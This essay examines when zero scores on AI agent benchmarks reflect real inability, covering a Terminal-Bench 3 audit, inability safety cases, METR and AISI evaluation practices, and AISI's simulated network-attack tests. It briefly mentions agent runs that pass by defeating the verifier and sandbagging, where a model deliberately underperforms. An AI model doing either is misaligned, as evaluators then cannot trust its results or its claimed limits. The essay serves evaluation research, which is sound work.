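In September 2026, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues published an audit of the records from the making of Terminal-Bench 3. The records cover 1,081 proposed additions and changes, 639 scored tasks, 28,801 runs and $105,933 of logged spending on agents. No agent honestly passed 125 of the 639 tasks, so a leaderboard would show each of them as 0%. The researchers applied a fixed series of checks and gave each task the first label that fitted.

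1. If the author's reference solution fails, the task has a broken reference solution (14 tasks).
2. If infrastructure failures account for at least half of the agents' failures, the task is infrastructure-limited (8 tasks).
3. If there is firm evidence that a run can pass by defeating the verifier, the task is passable only by an exploit (4 tasks).
4. If at least one reference run is on record and every recorded one passed, the task is a certified unsolved candidate (78 tasks).
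5. Any other task is uncertified (21 tasks).

Because each task gets only one label, the first three counts don't show how common each fault is. A task with both a broken reference solution and unreliable infrastructure is counted only under the broken solution. The exploit count is also probably too low, because the researchers required a surviving file or other artifact that defeats the check, and didn't accept a suspicious score or access to the verifier's files as proof.

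A task with no passes can mean different things, as two examples show. Agents attempted iron-codex 33 times without an honest pass. Its reference solution works, infrastructure failures were not the main problem, and the median failed run produced 275,373 tokens of output, so the result may show a limit of current agents. Agents attempted pipeline-tied-weights 18 times without a pass, but every attempt ended in an infrastructure failure before any substantial work had begun, so the result gives no evidence about what agents can do.

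A passing reference run doesn't rule out infrastructure trouble. Reference runs passed on 85 of the 125 tasks, but on six of those, infrastructure failures accounted for at least half of the agents' failures. A reference run makes no calls to a language model and may finish much sooner than an agent's run, so it can miss problems that stop an agent. Moving the threshold to nearby values changed the labels of only one to three tasks.

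Only 25 of the 78 certified tasks had two or more recorded reference runs, and even that is thin evidence of reliability. A reference solution's result may also depend on the environment it runs in. *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatically generated verifiers, reports that in the researchers' environment, the reference solutions for the later Terminal-Bench 4.0 failed their own tests on 22 of 66 tasks, and the tests gave no verdict on ten more. That environment may be at fault rather than the benchmark, but a model's failures there would be just as hard to interpret.

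Some of the audit's evidence depends on judgement. On 53 contested runs, a panel of automatic judges was unanimous on 48, but its majority verdict matched the hand-assigned label on only 41. If both figures cover the same runs, the panel was unanimous but disagreed with the hand label at least seven times, so agreement among the judges is a poor guide to accuracy. The researchers tried to overturn 12 selected labels and overturned none.

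The audit isn't independent either, because one of its co-authors, Bercovich, is a senior reviewer for the benchmark. But its findings are unflattering to Terminal-Bench, since the available evidence doesn't support treating 47 of the 125 zeros as agent failures.

### What a certified zero leaves open

The audit doesn't check whether the reference solutions rely on information the agents lacked. If every agent failed the earlier Terminal-Bench task, whose instructions omitted where to save a script, the screen would certify it as unsolved if the infrastructure worked and nobody defeated the verifier. Some of the 78 reference solutions may use only what the agents could see, but a passing run can't show which ones do.

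Human reviewers checked for missing information when deciding which proposals to accept. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues used a language model to classify the main reason for rejecting each of 555 proposals. On average, agents passed 17% of the time on proposals rejected as ambiguous or underspecified, 18% on those rejected as broken or unpredictable, and 10% on those rejected because the verifier was too narrow or the task too hard. An underspecified task that the reviewers missed would therefore have a low pass rate and look like a hard task.

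The researchers propose, but have not run, an experiment that would keep the task, model, harness, tools and budget fixed and add hints, chosen in advance, one level at a time over repeated runs. If a small hint reliably turns failure into success, the agent may have lacked a fact rather than an ability. If the agent succeeds only after a lot of guidance, it is more likely that the task itself is difficult.

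For a server with an expired certificate, the first hint might be that the fault concerns secure connections. The next might point to the certificate, another might give the command that prints its expiry date, and the last might give the whole repair. If an agent fails even with the last hint, either it can't carry out a repair it has been given, or the tool or the verifier is faulty.

A model given a hint is also a privileged control, so if it passes, the author still has to check whether it could have found the hinted fact on its own.

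Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Testing four levels of hints, with five runs at each level for all 78 tasks, would take 1,560 runs. That is roughly $6,400 at the average of about $4 per agent run in the records, though hard tasks will cost more than average. The researchers also mention needing approval from the benchmark's owners and review by experts in each field.

Hints may not help an agent that is too slow. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended at the time limit. With the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in one harness than in another. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, so the slower harness had made the model look less capable than it was.

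Their repairs include a "feasibility floor", which requires the reference solution and verifier to run reliably within the task's resources. Where a limit was too tight, they generally raised it to at least 1.5 times what those runs needed. The margin protects a correct solution from small delays, but it doesn't show that an agent has enough time. If a prepared script takes two minutes, a limit of three minutes could satisfy the rule but leave an agent little time to work out what the script should contain.

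### When failure looks like safety

A broken task understates a model's ability, which in a test for dangerous abilities makes the model look safe. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the standard form of an inability argument, which aims to show that a system is too weak to cause unacceptable harm. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, identifies plans the system could follow to cause such harm, then designs proxy tasks that any system capable of carrying out those plans should be able to do. If the system fails the proxy tasks even after training on them, the developer concludes that it can't carry out the plans.

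Failing the proxy tasks doesn't show that a model lacks a dangerous capability if the tasks can't be done. Suppose a developer sets the floor at 12 of 20 hacking tasks and will treat any model that reaches it as dangerous. If nine of the tasks are broken, no model can solve more than 11, so none will be treated as dangerous, however capable it is. The developer also has less reason to look for the fault than after a disappointing score on a coding benchmark, because a low score is the result it hoped for.

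Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, divide the argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into smaller claims that need evidence. They consider two ways a test could understate a model's ability. Evaluators might not try hard enough to bring it out, or the model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A broken task is neither of these, so it would have to be found through the independent reviews or further analyses that the template recommends for ruling out evaluation errors.

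The template also recommends measuring how people at different skill levels perform on the tasks, to decide what score should cause concern. If a person solves a task with the same tools and information as the model, that also shows the floor is reachable. But Goemans and colleagues also accept expert estimates of human performance, which can't reveal a broken server.

Guidelines from METR (2024) address broken tasks more directly, though METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". Evaluators read the failed runs and separate real limits of the model from spurious failures. Task bugs always count as spurious, including missing files, incorrect scoring, and information that human testers used without noticing but that the agent couldn't access. Evaluators can fix the fault and rerun the task, continue from the point of failure, or count the run as a success. The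 last option may overstate the model's ability, but that is the safer error when testing whether a model is dangerous.

METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which does badly unless its prompt contains a password. This is a positive control for the evaluators' methods. If they can't bring out an ability they know is there, then failing to find it in a new model is only weak evidence that the new model lacks it.

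*Configuration Validation*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's cyber evaluation toolkit, Inspect Cyber, says the most important check before running an evaluation is that it can be solved. Developers run a solution script in place of the model and score the result as usual. Any score below perfect suggests a fault. The institute gives the example of a change in Kali Linux, an operating system used for security testing, that made many evaluations impossible. Developers who reran their solutions automatically would have noticed quickly, while others might have blamed the models.

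AISI defines a solvable evaluation as one that an agent will complete if it takes all the right actions. This definition covers only the instance claim, so a script with the password written into it would satisfy it, but the same page advises developers to keep privileged knowledge out of their solution scripts. A developer who follows this advice and runs the script under the agent's limits has a matched control. AISI's version of the public hacking benchmark *Cybench* for the same toolkit comes with solution scripts, though apparently not for every challenge.

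### The Last Ones

AISI's test "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from reconnaissance to full control. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, experts build such tests, and this one has four subnets with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network but, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, without login credentials. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

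Until April 2026, no model had finished the test. A single broken step could look like a limit of the models. If a service needed for step 23 had stopped working, no run would have got past step 22. A run that reaches step 22 without cheating shows that the route works up to that point, but it is no evidence about later steps.

The first complete runs came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Both models had ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each.

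Mythos Preview's complete runs show that a model can find the whole route for itself within the budget that Opus 4.6 had. A solution script could have shown only that all 32 steps worked. If AISI didn't change the network between the tests, an unreachable floor can't explain why Opus 4.6 failed. But AISI gave two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, only 10 million tokens. The complete runs don't show that 10 million tokens are enough, unless one of those runs finished within that budget.

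The failures still don't show which ability a model lacked. AISI notes in its later comparison of open models that one can't tell from the record of completed steps whether a model lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or can't keep a long plan going.

Ten failures are also weak evidence that a model can't do something. Even if Opus 4.6 had a true success rate of 26%, it would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. A success rate that high would matter because an attacker can keep trying. The difference in complete runs between the two models could also be luck. If they were equally likely to finish and three of their 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The difference in average steps is better evidence that Mythos Preview was the stronger model.

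Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other network test, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. Starting it past those sections would have tested that ability separately. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, so the floor was reachable, at least for that version.

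A model that fails a task under one token budget may solve it under a larger one, so a failure doesn't always mean the model lacks the ability. To keep results comparable over time, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter cyber tasks. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks but was less reliable on the sixth. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt.

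The feedback a model receives also affects what its result shows. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested models with budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual. In one condition, they told the model whether each answer was correct and let it submit up to 999 times. A pass in that condition shows that the floor is reachable with feedback. Such feedback may be realistic for hacking, because an attacker can often see whether a break-in worked, but someone using a model on an unsolved mathematics problem would not have it.

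A test used to support an inability claim should give the model what an attacker could give it, which may be more than evaluators usually provide. For example, an attacker who has stolen an employee's password can include it in the prompt. Suppose a model fails "The Last Ones" without credentials but finishes it when given a password at the start. The failure is a fair result for the test as AISI set it, but the developer can't use it to claim that the model would be harmless if used by someone who has a password.
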